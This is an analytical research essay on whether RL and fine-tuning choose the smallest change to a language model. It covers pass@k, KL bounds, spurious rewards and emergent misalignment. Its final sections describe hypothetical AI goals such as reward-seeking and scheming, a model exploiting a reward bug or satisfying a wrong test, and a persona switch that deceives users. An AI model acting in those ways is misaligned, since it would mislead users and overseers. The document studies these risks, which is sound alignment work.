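An adapter that matches full fine-tuning on a test may still change the model differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-Tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* (Shuttleworth et al.) compares the two in supervised training. Even when both methods scored equally well on the target task, LoRA added strong new singular directions to the weight matrices that were unlike any of the original ones, and full fine-tuning did not. Reducing the strength of these directions, called intruder dimensions, reduced forgetting.

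Behaviour outside the training task can also depend on adapter size. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) repeated the insecure-code experiment with adapters of 18 different ranks, from 2 to 512. Larger adapters imitated the insecure code better, but misalignment on other questions peaked at a rank of about 50 and then fell. Cundy suggests that an adapter with limited capacity amplifies an existing persona because it has no room to learn the narrow skill separately.

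If that is right, restricting the size of an edit could make its effects broader. But the evidence is weak. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, most of the effect came from two questions, and some misalignment remained at high ranks, where there should be little if the capacity explanation is correct. The low rates at small ranks also contrast with Turner and colleagues' success at rank 1, although they used different training data and adapter settings.

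### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

Many researchers think RL mostly draws out abilities that the starting model already has. They usually test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If the starting model can solve a problem within a few hundred attempts, RL has made it more reliable at that problem rather than able to solve it for the first time.

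Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths test, a 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9 points with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Models trained on a stronger model's answers stayed ahead of their base model at every number of attempts.

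Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k on maths problems, since grading covers only the final answer. Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems each model solved. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore seems unlikely to explain the result, at least on that test.

The pass@k curves of the base model and the RL-trained model can cross even if RL erases no knowledge. Suppose the base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 60% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 30%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%. RL has made the second solution rare, and a different prompt or a little more training might bring it back.

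Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point did not prevent this narrowing. When Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower.

It is also hard to say where a model's abilities end. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines the boundary as the set of problems a model can solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this set includes almost every problem, because a language model gives every token some probability and would eventually produce any short answer by chance. A more practical definition would include only the problems it can solve within a realistic number of attempts.

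Akgül and colleagues found that RL nearly always promotes tokens that were already among the starting model's top five. These tokens can still form a solution that the starting model would almost never have written. If a solution depends on 100 choices and the starting model makes each one correctly 30% of the time, it gets them all right about once in 10⁵² attempts. This weakens the argument, reported in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), that RL cannot extend a model's reasoning because it promotes tokens the model already ranked highly.

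### Longer training and newer results

Liu, Diao and colleagues made the best-known case that RL can give a model new abilities in *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged RL on varied tasks. They report improvements even on problems that the starting model failed no matter how many answers it sampled. Long runs on varied tasks also changed the most weights in the recount by Zhu and colleagues, so the short maths runs behind many of the small-update results may be a poor guide to longer runs on varied tasks.

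*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports parts of both positions. It found that short RL runs mostly taught the model the expected answer format. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient marking, which suggests that reasoning also improved. A separate test used 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but the problems were fairly easy, and its average success rate on them was 23.5% per attempt.

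To test the view that RL draws out abilities a model already has, Akgül and colleagues trained a model without it. They sampled answers from the starting model and kept only the problems it solved some of the time. They trained the model to favour tokens from its correct answers over tokens from its wrong ones, but only where it had been uncertain what to write next. With tens of problems and minutes of training on one GPU, this matched or beat full RL on maths tests across three model families. The method still needs an answer key, but the starting model generates all the reasoning used in training.

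Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether RL's gains come simply from making likely answers more likely. They applied a sampling method that does the same to three base models. The method recovered only 18% to 27% of RL's gain on a set of 500 competition problems, and gave no consistent improvement on harder problems.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote the answers, but the RL model's top choice of token replaced its own wherever the two differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of RL's gain on 120 hard problems. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL model usually did, alone recovered 35% of the gain. Inserting "Wait" according to a fixed rule cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%, so the RL model must have learned something about when to reconsider, not just to write "Wait" more often.

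The mixed model also did well with many attempts:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, base with RL tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, RL | 28.3% | 50.1% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, base with RL tokens | 27.2% | 51.7% | 72.5% |

The base and RL models score about the same at 256 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues found. But the mixed 4-billion-weight model solves about 6 points more than the RL model, so RL's choices can be useful in ways that the RL model's own pass@256 does not capture. The mixed model's lead over the base model could be due to chance, so the result does not establish that RL created new abilities. It does weaken the case for treating pass@256 as a measure of everything the model learned from RL.

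For short RL runs on maths with small open models, most of the improvement seems to come from abilities the starting model already had. This may not hold for longer and broader training. In the survey's assessment, RL mainly improves selection on problems where the model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour on problems slightly too hard for it.

### Which inferences are sound

Even if RL only draws out abilities a model already has, it can still change the model's behaviour greatly. A model that gives a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts has the same ability as one that gives it half the time, but the two are very different in practice.

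A small KL divergence does limit how much behaviour can change, on the prompts where someone has measured it. For any set of answers S, Pinsker's inequality gives

$$|\pi(S)-\pi_0(S)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

If the divergence over whole answers is 0.02, the share of any kind of answer can change by at most 10 percentage points. At a divergence of 2, the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing. The divergence over long reasoning answers can easily exceed 2, even when the two models agree closely on most tokens.

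An average over prompts can also hide a rare but drastic change. If a model's divergence is 10 on one prompt in 10,000 and zero on the rest, the average is only 0.001. A low average is therefore poor evidence that behaviour is unchanged in unusual situations, especially ones missing from the test prompts.

The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained are too few to store much new knowledge. An edit that small can greatly improve a model only if the model already had most of what the improvement relies on. Full fine-tuning that reaches the same score may have taught the model other things as well.

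The sparsity, rank and norm of a weight update do not limit how much behaviour changes unless we also know how sensitive the model is to that particular update. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, weight changes predicted forgetting much less accurately than KL divergence did. For small updates, Fisher information can measure the model's sensitivity, but only for the prompts used to estimate it. It is usually simpler to run the original and updated models on those prompts and compare their answers.

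## Whether training selects the smallest modification

RL usually changes a model less than SFT does, but this doesn't establish that training selects small changes. A run of a few hundred tiny steps can't move the weights far, whatever the model is learning. The smallest-modification hypothesis depends on four premises:

1. Many different modifications of the starting model earn the reward.
2. These modifications differ in size, on a stated measure.
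3. Training ends at one of the smallest.
4. It ends there because the modification is small, and not because the run took few steps or tiny ones.

There is good evidence for the first two. The third is false for the number of changed weights and doubtful for the other measures, and hardly anyone has tested the fourth.

### Testing the premises on each measure

Adewuyi and colleagues improved their models by training 20 random selections of weights that barely overlapped, which means that many different modifications can earn the reward. Mukherjee and colleagues compared optimisers and found that these modifications can also differ enormously in size. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths with four optimisers: SGD, SGD with momentum (which replaces each gradient with a running average of recent ones), RMSProp (roughly Adam without momentum) and Adam.

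| Optimiser | Divides by each weight's typical gradient? | Average score | Weights unchanged | Effective rank, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | no | 70.0 | 99.99% | 26% |
| SGD with momentum | no | 67.3 | 99.99% | 26% |
| RMSProp | yes | 71.1 | 86.47% | 85% |
| Adam | yes | 69.5 | 91.30% | 88% |

The scores are close, given that two of the six tests have only 30 problems each. But the two optimisers that divide by the typical size of the gradient changed roughly a thousand times as many weights as the two that don't. The low rank under SGD comes partly from its sparsity, because a matrix's rank can't exceed its number of nonzero entries, and 0.01% of the entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is only about 1,700. Whether measured by rank or by the number of weights changed, the size of the change depends heavily on the optimiser, and Adam's is not among the smallest.

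The number of training steps and the learning rate limit how large the norm of the update can be. In these runs, 270 Adam steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ can move a weight by about 0.00027 at most, which is less than 3% of a typical weight of 0.01. These settings guarantee a small norm, so a small norm is no evidence for the fourth premise.

The evidence for the fourth premise is strongest when the size of a modification is measured by KL divergence. In the ParityMNIST experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues tried 15 learning rates between 3×10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ and could train to convergence. SFT on arbitrary labels still moved the network further than RL did at the same accuracy, and a smaller step budget for RL can't easily explain the difference. However, SFT's success on the oracle labels suggests that RL did not reach the closest solution, which an idealised version of RL would provably reach.

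The fourth premise also fails for description length, but for a different reason. An RL-trained model has a short description whatever it has learned, because it can be rebuilt from the starting model and a record of its rewards. That record is short because the training budget limits how many rewards the run collects. Training might also favour the solution with the shortest description, but this is hard to check because no program can compute shortest descriptions in general.

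### When gradient descent ends at the nearest solution

In one simple setting, training provably ends at the smallest change. Suppose the model's output is linear in its weights, the model has more weights than training examples, and it learns by gradient descent on squared error. Let the rows of a matrix X be the examples, and let y be the list of targets. The loss is ½‖Xw − y‖², and each step is

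$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,X^{\top}(Xw_t - y).$$

If no example is a combination of the others, infinitely many choices of w fit the data perfectly. Call the starting weights w₀ and the weights at the end of training w*. A short argument shows that w* is the closest solution to w₀:

1. Multiplying any list of numbers by Xᵀ gives a weighted sum of the rows of X. Every step adds such a sum, so the total change w* − w₀ is also a weighted sum of the rows.
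2. Let v be any other solution. Since Xv and Xw* both equal y, X(v − w*) = 0. The difference v − w* is therefore at right angles to every row of X, and so to w* − w₀.
3. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

$$\lVert v - w_0\rVert^2 = \lVert v - w^*\rVert^2 + \lVert w^* - w_0\rVert^2.$$

The first term on the right is positive, so v is further from w₀ than w* is. As long as the learning rate is low enough for training to converge, neither it nor the number of extra steps affects where training ends. This is what the fourth premise requires, and it holds because gradient descent never moves the weights in a direction that makes no difference on the training examples.

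"Nearest" here means nearest in Euclidean distance, and other optimisers imply other measures of distance. Suppose two weights start at zero and one training example requires w₁ + 3w₂ = 10. The gradient for w₂ is always three times the gradient for w₁, so gradient descent ends at (1, 3). Adam divides out this difference, so it moves both weights equally and ends at (2.5, 2.5).

| Solution | Weights changed | Norm | Largest change to one weight |
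|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent: (1, 3) | 2 | 3.16 | 3 |
| Adam: (2.5, 2.5) | 2 | 3.54 | 2.5 |
| Sparsest with the smallest norm: (0, 3.33) | 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Each solution is the smallest on a different measure, and neither optimiser reaches the sparse one. With more than one example, the solution Adam reaches isn't necessarily the smallest on any of these measures.

### Why the result does not carry over to RL on language models

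The proof fails for deep networks because their weights multiply one another. For example, suppose a network has the output ab + 0.1c, its three weights all start at zero, and the target is 1. Changing a or b alone has no effect while the other is zero, so gradient descent moves only c, which ends at 10. Setting a and b to 1 and leaving c at zero would also fit the target, with a change about a seventh as large.

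This failure depends on a and b starting at zero. If they start at 0.01, gradient descent ends close to the smaller solution. Fine-tuning also moves most weights so little that a network may behave almost linearly in them, in which case the linear result could be a good approximation. This is a reasonable argument for expecting changes with a small norm, but it is partly circular because it assumes that the weights barely move.

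In RL, a policy can approach a perfect reward but not reach it with finite logits. Training then has no nearest perfect solution to stop at, and the logits can keep growing as long as training continues.

Sampling also moves the model in directions the reward doesn't require. Suppose answers A and B are both correct. If a batch happens to contain more A's than usual, along with some wrong answers, the update can make A more likely relative to B, although this doesn't increase the reward. In the linear problem, a single example can't move the model in such a direction, because its gradient is a multiple of its own row.

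Policy gradient can stall even without sampling noise, as in the collapse that Huang and colleagues describe. They attribute the collapse to the shape of the expected reward, which is not concave even when each answer has its own adjustable score. The gradient can be almost zero while the policy is still far from optimal. Training may then stop before it reaches any modification that earns the full reward, let alone the smallest one.

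### A narrow and a general solution to the same data

The most direct comparison of rival solutions comes from *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, in which Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. A model could fit these examples by giving bad advice about medicine and behaving normally elsewhere, but ordinary fine-tuning produced a general solution, in which the model also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

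The narrow solution was hard to produce. Mixing in good advice on other subjects either left the model generally misaligned or prevented it from learning the bad medical advice. When good advice outnumbered bad by twelve to one, general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Penalizing KL divergence from the original chat model on questions outside medicine did produce the narrow solution.

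The researchers trained narrow and general versions of a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all at a single layer. They rescaled each one to a range of norms and measured the loss on the training data. They also added noise at right angles to the trained parameters to test how quickly each solution deteriorated.

| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers to general questions | about 40% | 0% |
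| Bad answers to medical questions | about 60% | up to 65% |
| Loss on the training data | lower | higher |
| Norm at the best scale | usually smaller | usually larger |
| KL divergence from the chat model | about twice as large | smaller |
| Effect of added noise | loss rises more slowly | loss rises faster |

When Soligo and colleagues removed the KL penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it became generally misaligned. A limited step budget can't explain this, because the model already had a narrow solution and moved away from it. Training seems to tend towards the general solution.

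But the experiment does not establish that the general solution wins because it is small. It is smaller in norm but larger in KL divergence, so which modification is smaller depends on the measure. Soligo and colleagues suggest that misalignment may occupy a direction in the network that is unusually effective at changing its output, which would explain how a smaller edit can have a larger effect. The general solution also fits the training data better, so gradient descent should move towards it even if the two solutions had the same norm.

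A model misaligned on everything fits medical data better than one misaligned only on medicine. In the discussion of the article, one of its authors suggests that this is because the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and mistakes add a lot to its loss. The SFT loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the training answer, so a few bad misses can outweigh many good predictions. If the general model always gives that answer a probability of 0.9, its average loss is 0.105. Suppose the narrow model gives it 0.97 on 98% of questions but 0.001 on the remaining 2%, where it fails to recognise the subject. Its average loss is then 0.168, although its average probability is higher, at about 0.95.

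If this explanation is right, the result may not carry over to RL. A pass-or-fail reward depends on the probability itself, not its logarithm, so the narrow model in this example would earn a higher average reward. OpenAI's experiments with o3-mini showed that RL can also cause emergent misalignment, but no published work has compared narrow and general solutions under RL in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues also failed to find a narrow solution when they tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject. None gave better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss, which makes it less likely that the general solution is an accident of one schedule. However, Soligo and colleagues sometimes got a narrow solution by repeating very few examples, about four for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for rank 32, although those models gave bad medical advice much less often. The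 amount and variety of data therefore also affect which solution a model learns.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate of misalignment can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, so these measurements are uncertain. It also describes the reason for such broad generalisation as an open question.

### What random rewards change

Random rewards can test whether training selects the smallest modification. If a coin toss decides the reward for each answer, every policy earns the same average reward, so the smallest change that earns it is no change. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, and its score on 500 competition problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

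An earlier version of the experiment compared more kinds of reward. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by co-author Nathan Lambert, reports gains of 24.6 points for rewarding correct answers, 21.2 for rewarding only wrong answers, 19.8 for rewarding only the format, and 15.8 for random rewards.

Much of the gain seems to come from a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing code, even though it can't run the code. Shao and colleagues found that training with spurious rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to more than 90%. That shift requires a KL divergence of at least 0.17, yet an unchanged model would have earned the same reward. The smallest-modification hypothesis can't explain this, so RL must be able to amplify common behaviours for other reasons.

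It is surprising that random rewards have any consistent effect. The advantage Â doesn't depend on the answer y and is zero on average, so the expected policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}[\hat A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = 0.$$

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. With a clipping range of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 stops contributing once its probability rises above 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping limits only decreases in its probability. Over many random updates, this could favour tokens that were already likely. Interconnects reports that tests without clipping supported this explanation.

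Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, where they calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They find that clipping mainly makes the model's answers less varied, which doesn't reliably improve them. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, whereas Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards often failed with Llama and OLMo. Chen and colleagues propose that a strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce few mistakes. This could explain why training on random rewards does a strong model little harm, but it explains less clearly why the model would improve.

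The model may also have seen the test problems during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5's training data included common benchmark problems, which would make these results unreliable. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the 500 competition problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

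Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that training with random rewards improved results on newly generated problems. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each source of answers. One checkpoint came from the end of the model's main pretraining, and the other from slightly later, when its developers had begun training it on more selective data.

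| Who wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The best runs are far above the average, so random rewards mostly produce modest gains and occasionally a very large one. Even so, the same training data affected the two checkpoints very differently. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, but never exceeded 23% when the whole prompt was random.

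These results fit a weaker claim than the smallest-modification hypothesis, which is that the starting model makes some behaviours easy to strengthen, and almost any training that elicits them may strengthen them. Most of this evidence comes from short runs, and Lambert expects RL with far more computing power to teach new behaviours instead of mainly eliciting existing ones.

### Longer runs and scattered endpoints

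If training settled on the smallest sufficient change, the change should stop growing once the reward stops rising. In the PPO runs that Wu and colleagues examined, it kept growing. The PRIME run supports the hypothesis better, because its sparsity levelled off. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that all the models they studied might be severely undertrained, and that sparsity might disappear with much more training. They consider this unlikely because DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for over 20 times as many steps as the PRIME model and ended up similarly sparse. But the two models differ too much in size and training method for the comparison to be conclusive.

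Public models with the same starting point also differ widely in how much training changed them. Yu and colleagues found that the norm of JustRL's update is almost seven times that of DeepScaleR's. Wu and colleagues compared three RL models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that 85.7%, 76.7% and 46.5% of the weights were unchanged. In one SFT model in their study, based on a smaller Qwen model, 60.4% of the weights were unchanged, so its update was sparser than the densest of the three RL updates.

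These differences fit the hypothesis poorly but don't refute it. A model that changed more may also have learned more, and the hypothesis compares only changes that earn the same reward. The nearly orthogonal updates in separate RL runs are a more serious problem, because they suggest that chance strongly influences where a run ends. But there could be many equally small solutions in different directions. To rule that out, researchers would need to know how small a successful change can be.

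### An experiment to separate selection from a small step budget

A good test needs a task with more than one correct solution, where the solution closest to the starting model is known. Suppose a model is equally accurate on every problem in a set whether it works in words or in code, and the reward depends only on the final answer. Researchers could use SFT to prepare two starting models, one that uses words 80% of the time and another that uses code 80% of the time. In each case, the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model keeps the original mix.

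They would then run RL on both models, without a KL penalty, at several learning rates. Each run would continue for at least ten times as many steps as it needed to reach a chosen reward. The learning rate would have to stay constant, because a falling one would make any run level off. The weights would need to be in float32 so that rounding didn't hide small changes. At matched rewards, the two explanations predict different results:

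| Measurement | If training selects the smallest change | If a small budget keeps the change small |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of words and code | stays at 80 to 20 | drifts as training continues |
| Norm of the update | levels off at the same value for every learning rate | grows with the learning rate and the number of steps |
| Different random seeds | end close together, if there is one smallest change | end further apart in longer runs |

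A control run should shuffle the rewards among the answers to each prompt. This keeps the same advantages but breaks their connection with correct answers, so it estimates how far the optimiser moves a model when there is nothing to learn. If the model moves as far in the control as in the real run, most of the distance probably comes from noise and the step budget.

A levelling off in the model's distance from its starting point would not be enough to confirm that training selects the smallest change. GRPO stops updating on a problem once every sampled answer is correct, so a run could stop at a larger change than necessary. Researchers should therefore continue training each finished model with a penalty on its distance from the starting model. If the distance falls sharply while the reward stays the same, the original run had not found the smallest change.

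ParityMNIST would be an easy place to start because its networks are small and its closest policy is known. Researchers could also apply the distance penalty to public RL models without repeating the original training. That would test the third premise on models people use, but testing the fourth would require new runs with different step budgets.

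## What this would mean for the goals a model learns

Even if training did select the smallest modification that earns the reward, researchers could draw opposite conclusions about goals. Some might find this reassuring, because a small change leaves the model with dispositions it already had. Others might worry that a capable model already has detailed concepts of reward, graders and its own training, so making one of these its goal could also be a small change. Measurements of the weights can't settle the disagreement, because it depends on how the starting model represents goals. The closest evidence comes from models that learn to cheat on coding tests, and the results vary greatly with the starting model and the training method.

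### The case for reassurance

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest version of the reassuring argument in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting what people write requires some representation of their beliefs and aims. In their account, later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the system behaves.

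Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse characters because a model that can already simulate people pursuing goals needs to learn little more to simulate a helpful one. Nearly all of this later training also consists of conversations in which a human-like character could plausibly behave as the developers want. The researchers add that deep learning probably tends to adapt existing mechanisms, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals.

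Some of their evidence comes from the models' internals. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the fine-tuned version, and in one study they cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the fine-tuned model. But they warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

This argument requires a measure of how much new machinery a change adds to what the starting model already contains. Description length is the closest of the measures in earlier sections. Sparsity is a poor substitute because a sparse update could add new machinery, while a dense one could strengthen an existing character.

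A stricter version, which Marks and colleagues think is too strong for the evidence, treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, so each character gains or loses influence according to how well it predicts the training answers. This version does correspond to KL divergence, because its formula matches the one for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the log-probability of the training answer in place of the reward.

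Suppose a model is a mixture of three characters, and training shows it insecure code that nobody asked for:

| Character | Share at the start | Chance of writing such code | Share after one example | Share after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 98% | 1% | 64% | 5% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 31% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 50% | 16% | 64% |

Two examples are enough to make the rarest character the most common. The update adds no new character and is the smallest one that takes account of the evidence, but the model's behaviour changes greatly. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment in this way. A model can therefore move far from its usual character while still drawing on the characters it already had.

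The stock of characters also includes some that nobody would choose. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's training rewarded this goal. They mainly expect the reuse of characters to mean that dangerous behaviour will have familiar causes, such as ambition or resentment, which researchers can look for.

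A small change might produce a goal that belongs to no character. In one of their examples, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a dishonest Alice or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, neither character lies, but the system still deceives the user. A rule for choosing between characters could be a very small modification to the model.

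Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its characters explain. RL can create goal-directed behaviour without any characters to reuse, since networks that start from random weights can learn to play Go through RL. Marks and colleagues expect much larger amounts of RL to give models more opportunity to learn goals that don't come from characters, although they did not notice their account becoming less accurate as the amount of RL grew during 2025.

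### The case for worry

The worrying argument also starts from what the model learned in pretraining. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that models learn early what people mean by helpfulness and honesty, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations. But a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it. Both points apply equally to reward, approval and passing evaluations, which also appear in the training text. In Carlsmith's "nearest max-reward goal" story, training redirects the model towards whichever rewarded goal is easiest to reach from its current state.

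Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, ask which motivations would lead a coding model to behave in ways that training reinforces. They identify three groups that could earn the maximum reward:

- Reward-seekers pursue reward itself, or something closely tied to it.
- Schemers pursue some later aim and earn reward so that developers will deploy them.
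- Patchworks combine many narrow motivations, each of which works in some of the training tasks.

If the reward has flaws, a model with the motivation its developers intended may earn less reward than any of these. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to reach the maximum reward, so the intended motivation could still survive. The reward alone doesn't determine which motivation the model ends up with, and they survey other considerations that might. The table adds the persona argument and Carlsmith's story to their list.

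| Argument | What it compares | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of characters | New machinery needed, given the starting model | Characters the model can already simulate |
| Nearest rewarded goal | Distance between goals as the model represents them | Whichever is nearest, possibly scheming |
| Simplicity | Parameters needed to represent the motivation | Reward-seeking and scheming, because one goal covers every task |
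| Counting | How many goals of each kind exist | Scheming, because so many long-term goals lead to it |
| Speed | Computation needed for each answer | Patchworks over reward-seeking, and both over scheming |
| Path dependence | What each training step reinforces | Whatever was influential early on |

Only the first two arguments are about the size of a change, and neither measures it by sparsity, rank or norm. The simplicity argument is easy to confuse with them, but it is about how simple a goal is in itself, and a simple goal may be very different from anything the starting model does.

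Path dependence can make the smallest-modification hypothesis wrong. Each training step depends on the model's current habits, so the final change need not be the smallest or the best rewarded. For example, a model penalized early on for a crude form of cheating may never try a subtler form that would have earned more reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) presents a related view, that reward builds context-dependent habits into a model without necessarily becoming its goal. One of Turner's examples is a habit of grabbing trash whenever it comes into view.

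### Three goals that earn the same reward

Consider a model that earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. It might learn to help the user, to pass the tests or to obtain reward. As long as the tests are correct and the model can't cheat, all three goals lead to the same code. They come apart in other situations:

| Situation | Goal: help the user | Goal: pass the tests | Goal: obtain reward |
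|---|---|---|---|
| The tests are correct | Writes correct code | Writes correct code | Writes correct code |
| One test is wrong | Writes correct code and reports the test | Writes code that satisfies the wrong test | Writes code that satisfies the wrong test |
| A bug gives full reward to any answer | Writes correct code | Writes code that passes | May exploit the bug |
| There are no tests and no reward | Writes correct code | Unclear | Unclear |

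A very simple example shows why we can't use an update's sparsity and rank to predict which goal a model will learn. Suppose a model rates each program on whether it helps the user, whether it passes the tests and whether it earns reward. The program's score is a weighted sum of these three ratings, and the weights start at zero. In training, good programs have the ratings (1, 1, 1) and bad ones (0, 0, 0), and the model has to learn to give good programs a score of 6.

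Now suppose one test is wrong. A correct program has the ratings (1, 0, 0), and a program written to satisfy the wrong test has (0, 1, 1). The table shows which program the model prefers after four possible changes to its weights.

| Change in weights | Weights changed | Rank | Norm | Preferred program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the user: (6, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 6 | the correct one |
| Pass the tests: (0, 6, 0) | 1 | 1 | 6 | the one that satisfies the wrong test |
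| Obtain reward: (0, 0, 6) | 1 | 1 | 6 | the one that satisfies the wrong test |
| All three equally: (2, 2, 2) | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | the one that satisfies the wrong test |

The three pure goals tie on every measure. Gradient descent on squared error would reach the mixture, which has the smallest norm. The mixture scores the wrong program higher, 4 to 2.

The result changes if the starting model represents helpfulness more strongly. Suppose the helpfulness rating is 2 instead of 1 for any program that helps the user. Gradient descent then ends at (2, 1, 1), and the correct program wins by 4 to 2. The update still has rank 1 and still changes three weights, so the different result comes from how strongly the starting model represented each concept.

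Ranking goals by how few weights must change to learn them could give an arbitrary result. If the model stored helpfulness in one neuron and reward across a hundred, learning to pursue reward would change a hundred times as many weights. But that difference would come from how this model stores the two concepts, and another model might store them the other way round.

KL divergence on the training answers can't rank the goals either, because they all produce the same answers. It might separate them if the model writes out its reasoning and mentions its goal. Otherwise, researchers need situations where the goals lead to different behaviour. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) creates such situations by fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

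### Which goal gets ahead

The research group Geodesic has studied how the starting model might decide between goals that earn equal rewards. In Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics*, a model's behaviour is a mixture of motivations. An aligned and a misaligned motivation succeed equally often in training and differ only in new situations. If π_A and π_M are their shares of the mixture, R is the reward they both earn and R̄ is the average reward, exact policy gradient in small steps gives

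$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_M} = (\pi_A-\pi_M)(R-\bar R).$$

When the aligned motivation is ahead and some attempts still fail, the right side is positive, so the aligned motivation's lead keeps growing. If the misaligned motivation starts ahead, its lead grows instead.

Suppose the aim of helping the user drives 12% of attempts, the aim of obtaining reward drives 8%, and both always succeed, while the other 80% of attempts fail. By the time policy gradient training has raised the success rate to 99%, helping drives about 89% of attempts and reward about 10%. If reward starts at 12% and helping at 8%, reward ends at about 89% instead, and the success rate rises along the same curve. As with answers A and B in the earlier example, policy gradient increases the leading aim's share more than the smallest-modification hypothesis predicts.

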